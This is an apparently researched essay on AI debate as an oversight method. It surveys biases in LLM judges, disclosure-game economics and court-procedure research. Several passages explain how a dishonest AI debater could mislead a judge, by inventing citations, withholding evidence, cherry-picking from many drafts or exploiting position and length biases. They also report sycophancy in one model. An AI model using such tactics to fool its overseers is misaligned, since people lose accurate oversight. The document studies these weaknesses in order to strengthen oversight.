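Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the decided comparisons, although the average gap was only about 14 words. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57 per cent. They had no human ratings, so they cannot say how much of the original preference was a mistake, since the longer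 summaries may have been somewhat better.

Order effects are easier to classify as errors, because swapping two summaries cannot change which is better. With summaries of equal length, swapping them changed the preferred summary in 24 per cent of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53 per cent for the least consistent. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so the direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 per cent when judges could declare a tie and were asked to reflect on each criterion before choosing.

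If the designer assigns the order at random, the players cannot exploit this position bias, and it becomes random error. A judge who follows position in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs in effect tosses a coin in those pairs, which is the same as flipping 12 to 27 per cent of all verdicts. By the formula for random flips, a close contest would then need about 1.7 to 4.5 times as many debates. If a player could choose its position, the bias would be a systematic, truth-independent error.

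Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 AI judges for 12 biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For style biases, they removed a cue, such as confident wording, from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The table shows the percentage of each judge's initially correct verdicts that became wrong. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows the net fall in accuracy across all 12 biases, in percentage points.

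| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Order | All 12 | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 2.1 |

The last two columns differ because judges also change their verdicts for no good reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 384 correct verdicts into wrong ones, but also 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones. Much of its apparent 10 per cent sensitivity may therefore be instability. All four models are now old, and the stronger ones did better, so current models may be even less biased.

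Accuracy on ordinary cases did not predict resistance to the cues. Two of the reward models (models that score answers during training) each ranked about 83 per cent of the original pairs correctly, but the cues overturned 11 per cent of one model's correct verdicts and 23 per cent of the other's.

The preferences for length, formatting and confidence look truth-independent, but the experiment cannot confirm this because Zhou and colleagues always gave the stylistic cue to the worse answer. They measured something close to b_F but left b_T unknown. The two may well differ for citations, because a dishonest debater can invent an authority for any claim if the judge does not look it up, while an honest one can cite only real authorities.

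### Plausible explanations and missed mistakes

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 AI judges an image, a question and a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. With a plain explanation, the judges rejected 29.7 per cent of wrong answers, down from 42.4 per cent, and 12.6 per cent of right answers, down from 23.3 per cent. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect.

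The analysis used signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts an answer. On average, explanations made the judges readier to accept an answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Consistent with this, J fell only from 19 to 17 percentage points. This greater readiness to accept is the clearest case of a truth-independent error in AI judges. It matters most in consultancy, where one player explains its answer unopposed, whereas in a debate both sides explain.

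Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became better at rejecting wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a second set of images. In another test, Cai and colleagues used easy questions that the judges themselves answered correctly 93 per cent of the time. Persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 84 to 77 per cent. This test included only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether the judges became more lenient in general or worse at spotting errors.

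Zhou and colleagues exclude what they call judgement errors from their benchmark of biases. These errors come from weak knowledge or reasoning, as when a judge accepts that the square root of 36 is 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". In an oversight game, such errors are truth-correlated, like the blind spot for 91, because a sound argument contains no such mistake for the judge to miss. A judge could therefore do well on a benchmark of biases and still have the weaknesses that most favour lying.

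### Judges that resemble the player

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). It is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own text because that text is better (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026). *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a "reported or expected" range of 10 to 25 per cent, which is not a new measurement. Zarei and colleagues used one model as both writer and judge, and found no overall self-preference compared with the other judges.

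When two copies of the same model compete, a judge that prefers familiar phrasing would favour both copies equally, but a judge that shares a false belief with them would favour whichever copy asserts it. Either bias could explain why Qwen3 8B got worse when it trained on its own verdicts in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues.

Findings about one kind of judge apply only partly to the other. The rhetoric that Liu and colleagues had screened on AI models also swayed people. But in simulated court cases, sympathy for a party swayed human judges even when it was legally irrelevant, and did not sway the language models in *Judge AI* (2026). The list of known weaknesses is also incomplete. The automated search in *BiasScope* (2026) started from a library of known biases and found new ones in a small AI judge.

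## Disclosure games: when interested parties reveal the truth

A player can mislead a judge by leaving something out, without using a fallacy, a false citation or a confident tone. Economists have studied this since about 1980 in *disclosure games*. A *sender* has evidence about the quality of something, such as a product, and a *receiver* decides what to pay for it. The sender wants the highest price whatever the quality, and may hide evidence but cannot forge it. The receiver plays the judge's role, so a disclosure game with one sender is like a consultancy in which the consultant can stay silent but cannot lie.

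### Unraveling

Suppose that quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and that the receiver pays the quality they expect. If every sender stays silent, each is paid the average, 2.5. Senders with quality 3 or 4 can get more by showing their evidence, so they show it. The receiver can then work out that a silent sender has quality 1 or 2, and pays 1.5. Now the sender with quality 2 does better to disclose. Only a sender with quality 1 would still stay silent, so the receiver pays a silent sender 1, and that sender gains nothing by hiding. The receiver ends up knowing every quality, although the senders cared only about what they were paid.

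Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that full disclosure is the only reasonable outcome of such a game, and credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman. In the example, the argument is that every sender can prove its quality, so in equilibrium none receives less than its product is worth. If the receiver's expectations are right on average, the average payment equals the average quality, 2.5. If one sender received more than its product was worth, another would have to receive less, and none does, so each receives exactly what its product is worth.

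Milgrom calls the receiver's attitude in this equilibrium "extreme skepticism". If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it only just meets the standard.

This scepticism depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must know what the salesman wants and be able to tell when something is missing. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." There is also a bad Nash equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman says nothing useful, much like the one Anil and colleagues found in the prover–verifier game. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act sensibly on any report he receives.

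Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates also hears a limited number of arguments, but does not account for how they were selected.

### Receivers who take silence at face value

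Now suppose that 80 per cent of receivers are naive and always value silence at 2.5, and that senders cannot tell which kind of receiver they face. Senders with quality 3 or 4 still disclose. The sophisticated receivers conclude that silence means 1 or 2, and value it at 1.5. On average, silence is therefore worth

0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3.

A sender with quality 2 would get only 2 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does the sender with quality 1, and unraveling stops after the first step. Milgrom's proof no longer applies because receivers are no longer right on average. Averaged across all four qualities, they now pay 2.9 for products worth 2.5.

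If fewer than half of the receivers are naive, the sender with quality 2 still discloses and unraveling is complete. If more than two thirds are naive, that sender hides its quality. Between those shares, either outcome can be an equilibrium, depending on what the sophisticated receivers expect.

A small naive minority is harmless here only because the quality scale has so few steps. If quality is instead equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and a share *n* of receivers naively value silence at 50, every sender below 100*n*/(1 + *n*) can hide. This cutoff is about 9 when 10 per cent of receivers are naive and about 44 when 80 per cent are.

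A judge who treats silence as uninformative helps only senders with bad news, because senders with good news do better by showing it. In the earlier payoff model, this error adds to b_F and leaves b_T at zero.

### Disclosure in the laboratory and at the box office

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, and the receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average.

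The receivers' guesses largely followed from their stated beliefs about silent senders, so carelessness does not explain the failure to unravel. Without repeated feedback, many receivers thought too highly of silent senders. A judge in an oversight game may have the same problem, because nobody can tell the judge afterwards what the right answer was on the questions that most need oversight.

In a related experiment, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied whether receivers could verify messages and whether senders had to commit to a way of reporting. In theory, commitment reduces disclosure when messages are verifiable, because it lets senders stick to a policy of hiding information that they would otherwise be driven to reveal. It makes communication more informative when messages are unverifiable, because receivers have no reason to believe a sender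 who hasn't committed to reporting informatively. Participants responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but when messages were verifiable, some committed senders revealed too much, as if they were not committed.

The best-known field evidence comes from films. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they release it without doing so, which is called a *cold opening*. Moviegoers who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would take the lack of reviews as a bad sign. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that among 1,303 widely released films, cold openings were associated with 10 to 30 per cent more box-office revenue in the United States and with disappointed fans.

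A companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), covers the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics, and these ranked on average about 32 percentile points lower in critics' ratings than the others. The researchers compared revenues while controlling for a film's ratings, budget, advertising, genre and number of cinemas. If moviegoers had inferred quality correctly from the missing reviews, withholding a film should have made no difference to its revenue.

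But the premium may have other causes. Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, and may choose ones that audiences will pay to see whatever the critics write. Horror and suspense films were especially common among the cold openings. Brown and colleagues warn that they have no evidence of a causal effect. The premium was also statistically clear only from 2006 onwards. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found a 15 per cent premium in domestic cinemas but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This fits the theory, since most of those buyers could have read reviews by then.

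The same draft estimated that moviegoers reason only one or two steps ahead. A person who takes no steps assumes that a film without reviews is average, so a studio facing such people should withhold every below-average film. Yet studios withheld only 7 per cent of the films in that sample, as if they expected more suspicious audiences. The share later rose from about 6 per cent in 2000–2005 to 18 per cent in 2006–2009, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning how naive their audiences were. A studio releases at most a few dozen films a year, whereas a model in training can test how a judge reacts to silence many thousands of times.

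### Adding a sender with the opposite interest

Milgrom and John Roberts asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) whether competition between senders can make up for a receiver's lack of sophistication. Suppose the seller now has a rival who wants the price to be low and has the same evidence. The receiver is naive and pays 2.5 if neither of them shows it. If quality is 2, the seller stays silent, but the rival shows the evidence and the price falls to 2. If quality is 3, the seller shows it. Whatever the quality, silence costs one of them money, so that one shows the evidence. The receiver doesn't need to be suspicious, or even to know what each of them wants.

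The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* summarises the conditions. The parties must have the same information, both must have verifiable evidence of the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that a naive receiver would reach if it had all the facts.

Competition between senders reveals the truth only if one of them would gain from exposing it and has the proof. If the second sender is a retailer who also wants a high price, neither sender reveals a quality of 1 or 2. If the second sender is a rival who wants a low price but has no access to the test results, a product of quality 2 still sells for 2.5.

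A debate between two copies of the same model meets some of these conditions by design. The debaters have much the same knowledge, and because the game is zero-sum, a debater defending the true answer always benefits if the judge reaches it. If both defend false answers, neither benefits from revealing the truth while keeping its answer, although either could gain by switching to the true answer if it could prove it. The design cannot guarantee that an honest debater has evidence that the judge can verify and will understand.

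### Forged and misread evidence

If the seller and the rival can freely forge test reports, the seller always presents one that shows 4, and the rival always presents one that shows 1. A receiver who averages the two pays 2.5 whatever the quality. A sceptical receiver does no better, because the pair of reports is the same for every product. The receiver therefore learns nothing, even though the two senders' interests are fully opposed.

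Misreading can do as much damage even when all the evidence is genuine. Suppose the receiver mistakes the report on a product of quality 2 for proof of quality 3. The judge who takes 91 for a prime makes the same kind of mistake. The seller, who would otherwise have hidden the report, now shows it. The rival has only the same report to offer in reply, so the price is 3. The rival could try to explain the misreading, but then the receiver would have to judge the explanation too.

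Evidence can be reliable even if it can be forged, as long as forging it costs more than the forger would gain. A seller who would gain 2 by passing off quality 2 as quality 4 won't do so if the forgery costs 3. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* builds a theory of legal evidence on such costs. In that model, a person's fine depends on the evidence they present, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how they behaved. Sanchirico concludes that unforgeable evidence is unlikely to be the best choice for the legal system, even when it is available.

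That model, however, is about deterring misconduct and does not directly involve finding the truth. Its conclusion also applies poorly to language models, which can often write a false argument about as easily as a true one. Some outside check has to put false arguments at a disadvantage, which is why some debate protocols use a program to check the debaters' quotations.

### Senders who may have nothing to show

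A sceptical receiver treats silence as a sign of bad news, but some senders are silent because they have no evidence. In 1985, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed disclosure by senders who may have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Milgrom had already suggested a similar setup, in which the amount of data the salesman holds varies and the buyer cannot verify it.

Suppose that 20 per cent of senders have no evidence, whatever their quality, and that a quarter of the other 80 per cent can prove that their quality is 1. If only these senders hide their evidence, they make up half of the silent group. The other half, who have no evidence, have an average quality of 2.5, so the silent group's average quality is 1.75. A sender who can prove a quality of 2 therefore discloses it, while one who can prove only a quality of 1 stays silent. If more than a third of all senders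 lacked evidence, those who could prove a quality of 2 would stay silent as well.

The receiver in this example is not naive and pays the right price on average, but underpays some senders and overpays others. Senders without evidence receive 1.75 for products worth 2.5 on average, while those hiding a quality of 1 receive 0.75 too much. A sceptical judge would similarly undervalue an honest player who knows the right answer but can't prove it.

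Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, but can then secretly run more and choose which results to disclose. The receiver does not know how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this number, and the sender could gain from selecting results after running its ideal experiment, no equilibrium gives the sender the payoff it would get under full commitment. The ability to select results then hurts the sender, because the receiver knows that favourable results may have been selected from many attempts. A judge should arguably be equally wary of a debater that can draft a thousand arguments and present the best one.

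### Fixing the rule in advance

A receiver who is bad at reasoning about motives can instead follow a rule. In the original example, the rule "pay 1 for silence" restores full disclosure even if no receiver understands why. But the rule is harsh when some senders have no evidence. If 20 per cent have none, paying 1 for silence gives an average squared pricing error of 0.70, compared with 0.475 for paying 1.75.

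No rule in this example has a lower squared error than paying 1.75, which is what a rational receiver would pay without commitment. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows that this holds much more generally. Under natural conditions on the evidence, a receiver who commits in advance to a reward for every possible disclosure gets the same outcome as one who decides after seeing what the sender discloses. In these games, a rule can therefore replace a rational receiver's judgement but cannot improve on it.

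The result depends on a *truth-leaning* equilibrium, in which senders tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding it, and the receiver takes unexpected disclosures at face value. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that such an equilibrium may not exist if the receiver has only a finite number of possible actions, as when a judge can only accept or reject an answer.

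Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, look for the best rule for a receiver who can check only one of two facts before deciding whether to accept a sender's request. The sender always wants the receiver to accept and can claim anything. Suppose each fact is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the receiver should accept only if the two numbers add up to at least 1. A receiver who ignores the sender, checks the first number and accepts if it is at least one half is wrong a quarter of the time. A receiver who lets the sender choose which number to check, and accepts if that number is at least two thirds, is wrong only a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

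Some error is unavoidable because different senders can pass the same check. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, an employer wants to hire someone only if both of their previous jobs went well, but has time to call only one former employer. Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. However the employer responds to an applicant who claims both jobs went well, either the good applicant is turned away or one of the others can get hired by making the same claim. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the probabilities of a mistake for these three applicants add up to at least 1. Even so, for problems with two facts, the best rule is never wrong more than a third of the time.

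Sometimes the best rule is to check at random. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Each witness has given one of ten possible accounts, and all combinations are equally likely. If the accounts are the same, the lawyer has to misdescribe at least one. A judge who tosses a coin to choose which witness to investigate makes a mistake in 5 per cent of cases. Any rule without randomness is wrong in at least 9 per cent, because the lawyer can plan around it.

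Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the best rule is credible, meaning that the sender has an optimal strategy that makes it worthwhile for the receiver to follow the rule even without being bound to it. The sender might not use that strategy, though, because the same game may have other, worse equilibria.

All these rules account for how senders will respond, unlike the fixed habits of a frozen judge, which may reward claims about facts it never checks.

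With two senders, a good rule may also depend on how their arguments relate to each other. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for rules that help a listener learn as much as possible from two opposed, informed debaters when debate is limited. If a debater answers an argument with one about something quite different, the listener may infer that the debater had no closer counterargument.

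In one of their experiments, people judged replies to an argument about Bangkok and found one about Manila more persuasive than one about a more distant city. People were applying the same scepticism about silence to the arguments a debater chose not to make. That scepticism is fair only if the debater knew of a closer argument and had room to use it.

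## Adversarial and inquisitorial courts as evidence about fallible fact-finders

In an *adversarial* procedure, each party to a dispute gathers and presents its own evidence, while in an *inquisitorial* procedure a neutral official does most of this. Either way, a judge or jury (the *fact-finder*) then decides what happened. AI debate follows the adversarial pattern, so research on courts offers some evidence about how debate might work with a fallible judge.

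In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaska describes how each procedure treats witnesses. In the inquisitorial procedure, the judge has a file summarising what the witnesses know, asks each one to tell their story, and then questions them. The parties add a few questions at the end, and coaching a witness is close to a crime. In the adversarial procedure, each party calls and prepares its own witnesses and cross-examines the other side's. The fact-finder mostly listens to two alternating, one-sided accounts. Real systems are less distinct. Emons and Fluet (2011) point out in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* that in civil cases the parties supply most of the evidence even in countries with inquisitorial courts, and that the main difference is how far the judge controls what they present.

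Court records cannot show which procedure is more accurate, because there is usually no independent record of the truth to compare with the verdicts. The evidence therefore comes from economic models and laboratory experiments.

### Getting someone to search both sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers investigators whose effort nobody can observe and whose pay can depend only on the final decision. Debate training has the same structure, since the players' rewards depend only on the verdict.

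Suppose a council may raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. Searching for a reason to raise it takes one unit of effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, as does searching for a reason to lower it. If both searches succeed, the reasons cancel out and the limit stays as it is. The council could hire one neutral investigator and pay a bonus whenever the limit changes. Searching one side earns the bonus 40 per cent of the time, and searching both earns it 48 per cent of the time, because the second finding sometimes cancels the first. The bonus has to be 12.5 units to make those extra 8 percentage points worth another unit of effort, so the council pays an average of 6 units for 2 units of effort.

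With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the limit moves in their direction, which happens 24 per cent of the time when both search. A bonus of about 4.2 units is enough to get both to search, and the council pays 2 units on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind could persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches.

The argument assumes that the fact-finder gives each finding its proper weight. If a vivid story about one accident moves the council as much as a year of traffic data, the bonus pays advocates to look for vivid stories.

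### Who should lose when nobody can prove anything

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which two opposing parties present their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one party, who then loses if neither side proves its case.

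Suppose a customer says that a builder's work was faulty, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the work was sound, the builder can prove it 80 per cent of the time. If it was faulty, the customer can prove it only 40 per cent of the time. Each stays silent if the evidence would hurt their case. When neither proves anything, there is a 75 per cent chance that the work was faulty, because a builder who had done it properly could probably have shown it. An arbitrator who rules against the builder whenever this happens is wrong in 10 per cent of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone is wrong in 20 per cent of cases if they discover the truth 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guess.

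This advantage depends entirely on how the arbitrator interprets silence. An arbitrator who tosses a coin when neither side proves its case is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, and one who rules for the builder is wrong 30 per cent. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's idea in the laboratory and found that their decision makers did not interpret silence in the way the advantage requires. Those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the disputed money equally.

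The builder's advantage can matter in a debate even between two copies of one AI model, which have much the same knowledge, because some claims are easier to prove than others. A debater who says that 91 is not prime can show that it equals 7 × 13, so a judge who hears no factors should lean toward believing that it is prime. To make this inference, the judge has to know which side should have had the easier proof, which may be hard on questions beyond the judge's understanding.

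### How a biased jury can reach the right verdict

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, study a jury that starts out biased and treats the parties' evidence as a random sample, although each party has selected what to show. They find that the jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, provided both parties choose to produce evidence.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of the facts in a case favour the plaintiff and the rest favour the defendant. Each party pays 1 for every fact it examines, and the amount in dispute is 250. Each party presents only the facts that help it, and the jury divides the money in proportion to the number of facts it hears for each side. In equilibrium, both parties examine 40 facts. The plaintiff presents 32 and the defendant presents 8, so the jury awards the plaintiff 80 per cent. This award is correct even though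 both parties selected their evidence, because they searched equally hard and more of the facts favoured the plaintiff.

Now suppose the jury starts as if it had already heard 5 facts for the defendant. The defendant then presents only 3, so the jury again counts 8 and the award is still 80 per cent. If this bias is worth 20 facts, however, the defendant presents nothing. The plaintiff presents more, about 43, but receives only 68 per cent. Once the bias reaches 200 facts, the plaintiff gives up.

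Farmer and Pecorino (2000) reply in *Does jury bias matter?* by adding the parties' decisions about whether to take part. They find that strong jury bias then tends to worsen the quality of the cases that reach court.

The result also depends on the kind of bias. The effect of a fixed head start disappears because the parties adjust to it. But if the jury counts every fact for the defendant twice, the plaintiff's award in the same example falls to 67 per cent, and more searching does not restore it. And if both sides could forge facts equally easily, the award would contain no information about the truth, as with the forged test reports. The result is therefore reassuring about a debate judge with a mild prejudice and honest evidence, but it offers little reassurance about a judge who overvalues a kind of argument that the false side can easily produce.

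When each party selects the evidence it presents, information can be lost even if the fact-finder is unbiased. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a model court that hears only the most favourable piece of evidence from each party with a neutral inquiry that averages a sample. Neither always does better. The two extreme pieces of evidence are a good guide to the truth when evidence falls within sharp limits around it, but a poor one when extreme findings are usually flukes.

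### Law students as investigators

In 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and Allan Lind reported that adversarial presentation reduced the effect of a decision maker's existing bias. They next studied the evidence itself in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), where 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a fictional stabbing case. The main issue was self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter in up to five rounds, at rising prices, and chose which ones to pass on to the court. Half worked for a client and could earn more from a favourable verdict. The experimenters told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found were favourable.

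Working for a client made students search harder only when the facts went against the client. When 25 per cent of the facts favoured the client, client-centred students bought 24.5 to 27.5 facts on average, compared with 19 to 21.5 for neutral students. The difference was not statistically significant when the facts were balanced or favourable. Client-centred students also passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, whereas neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found.

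The researchers then paired the students to see what a court would hear. The table shows the approximate share of evidence favouring one party. In the mixed pair, that party's lawyer is partisan and the other is neutral.

| Share found | Two neutral lawyers | Two opposing partisans | One partisan, one neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 88% |

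The number of different facts reaching the court was about the same in every case, between 18 and 20, so opposing partisans did not give the court the extra information that supporters of adversarial trials had expected. They did make a lopsided case look closer than it was. Lind and colleagues see this as protection against an unlucky first sample of the evidence, but acknowledge that it understates the stronger side's case when the sample was accurate. In a debate where most of the evidence supports the truth, the same effect would shrink the honest side's advantage without reversing it.

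The experiment had no fact-finder, so it cannot show whether anyone would have reached better verdicts. A judge who knew how partisans select evidence might have corrected for the distortion. The partisans in the experiment also could not fabricate facts.

Partisans may also mislead themselves, and so can present a weak case sincerely. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, reports that law students in a classroom exercise predicted outcomes that favoured their side within 40 minutes of being randomly assigned to it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of adversarial roles, describes similar distortions in how lawyers interpret evidence.

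Other laboratory work suggests that the better procedure depends on who knows about the hidden evidence. In an experiment published in 2000, Block, Parker and two co-authors found that inquisitorial questioning revealed more when only one party knew the damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure revealed more when the opponent had some clue to it. Likewise, an opposing debater is most useful when it knows enough to suspect what the other side is hiding.

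According to *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003), experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whichever kind their own country uses. That preference does not show which kind is more accurate, because a procedure can feel fair without being accurate.

### When exaggeration has a price

So far the parties have mostly selected genuine evidence, but in Emons and Fluet's model they can also falsify it. The plaintiff and defendant know the correct damages, but the arbiter does not. Testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating adds a cost of κ times the square of the exaggeration, so doubling the exaggeration quadruples this second cost.

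Suppose κ = 0.05 and the correct damages are 120. If the arbiter orders only the plaintiff to testify, the plaintiff exaggerates by 1/(2κ) = 10 and claims 130. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 10 and awards 120. If both parties must testify, each has only half as much influence on the award, so each exaggerates by 1/(4κ) = 5. They claim 125 and 115, and the arbiter again awards 120. The total cost of falsification falls from 5 to 2.5, although both parties now pay the fixed cost.

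Emons and Fluet assume an arbiter who knows exactly how much each party will exaggerate, but in their example an opponent can also help a less capable arbiter. An arbiter who believes the plaintiff's claim would award 130, while one who averages the two parties' claims would award the correct 120. Averaging gives the correct award because exaggerating costs both parties the same. If it cost the plaintiff half as much, the claims would be 130 and 115, and the average would be 122.5 instead of 120.

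When the parties choose whether to testify, they never both do so in equilibrium. The plaintiff testifies if damages are well above what the arbiter would otherwise award, the defendant testifies if they are well below, and neither does if the difference is small. This saves money where accuracy matters least. The inquisitorial arbiter does better when accuracy is worth very little or a great deal, because the arbiter can forbid testimony in the first case and require it in the second. If falsification is cheap enough and the fixed cost of testifying is low, requiring both sides to testify can be best however much accuracy matters.

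### Unequal budgets and inadmissible evidence

An opponent with too few resources may be unable to correct much. In the jury example, where the true award was 80 per cent, a plaintiff who can afford to examine only 10 facts presents the 8 favourable ones. The defendant's best response is to examine 60 and present 12, which reduces the award to 40 per cent. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' wealth limits what they can spend, so an inquisitorial system may be better because the state controls the budget.

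Using two copies of a model with the same word limit and computing budget removes the most obvious inequality between the sides, but one side can still have a harder task if it needs a long proof and the other needs only a slogan.

Courts also keep some evidence from the fact-finder. In US federal courts, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value. Rule 404 generally forbids using a person's character to argue that they acted in character on a particular occasion. A jury that overvalues such evidence may decide better without it, even though a perfect reasoner would want to hear everything.

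Courts exclude some evidence that could mislead a jury, and a debate could similarly ban arguments that exploit a known weakness in the judge, such as appeals to authorities that the judge cannot look up. This reduces the false side's advantage, but it can also remove honest evidence. Someone must also recognise the misleading argument before the judge hears it. In court, a trained judge can screen the evidence before a jury weighs it. A single AI judge that does both may be misled while deciding what to exclude.

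### AI advocates before AI judges

In June 2026, Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reported that stronger AI advocates won between 58 and 71 per cent of simulated cases. The figures come from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided between arguments by different advocates.

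Since each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, an advocate that won more than half its cases must have gained votes through its arguments. For each judge, Suttle and Lillis averaged the stronger advocate's win rate over all pairs of advocates, and these averages ranged from 58 to 71 per cent. For the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate's win rate ranged from 63 to over 90 per cent, depending on the judge.

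These figures are not error rates, because the researchers deliberately chose cases on which competent judges had disagreed. There was no correct answer to compare with, and a better argument should sometimes change a judge's mind. Advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case won slightly more often than copies that had not, which suggests that legal content had some effect. But the judges also responded to something that experts did not, since they consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an uncertain standard.

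A judge can also look hard to persuade because it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability. Yet reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict in 58 per cent of the trials that the researchers repeated, compared with 11 to 18 per cent for the large commercial models. When given only an argument against its initial view, it reversed that view 82 per cent of the time.

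Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. With its larger reasoning budget, it reversed its initial decision in 11 per cent of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55 per cent when the conversation also included that initial decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and note that a second advocate largely removes the problem because the model no longer has a single user position to agree with.

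The 58 to 71 per cent range applies to advocates of different ability. Neither of two copies of the same model should have an advantage in ability on average, although one side of a particular question may suit the model's style better.

Simulated juries have similar sensitivities. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that AI jurors formed early impressions that were hard to change, and that a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt their case. The simulation left out cross-examination and jury deliberation, two safeguards in real trials.

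### Safeguards that debates lack

The incentive to search carries over to AI debate fairly directly, because advocates and debaters both gain by finding what the other side has missed. Other results depend on legal institutions that a training run lacks unless its designers add them. Perjury law penalizes witnesses for false testimony, which corresponds to a higher κ in Emons and Fluet's model. Appeals let a second court correct some mistakes, whereas an ordinary training run turns each verdict into a reward immediately.

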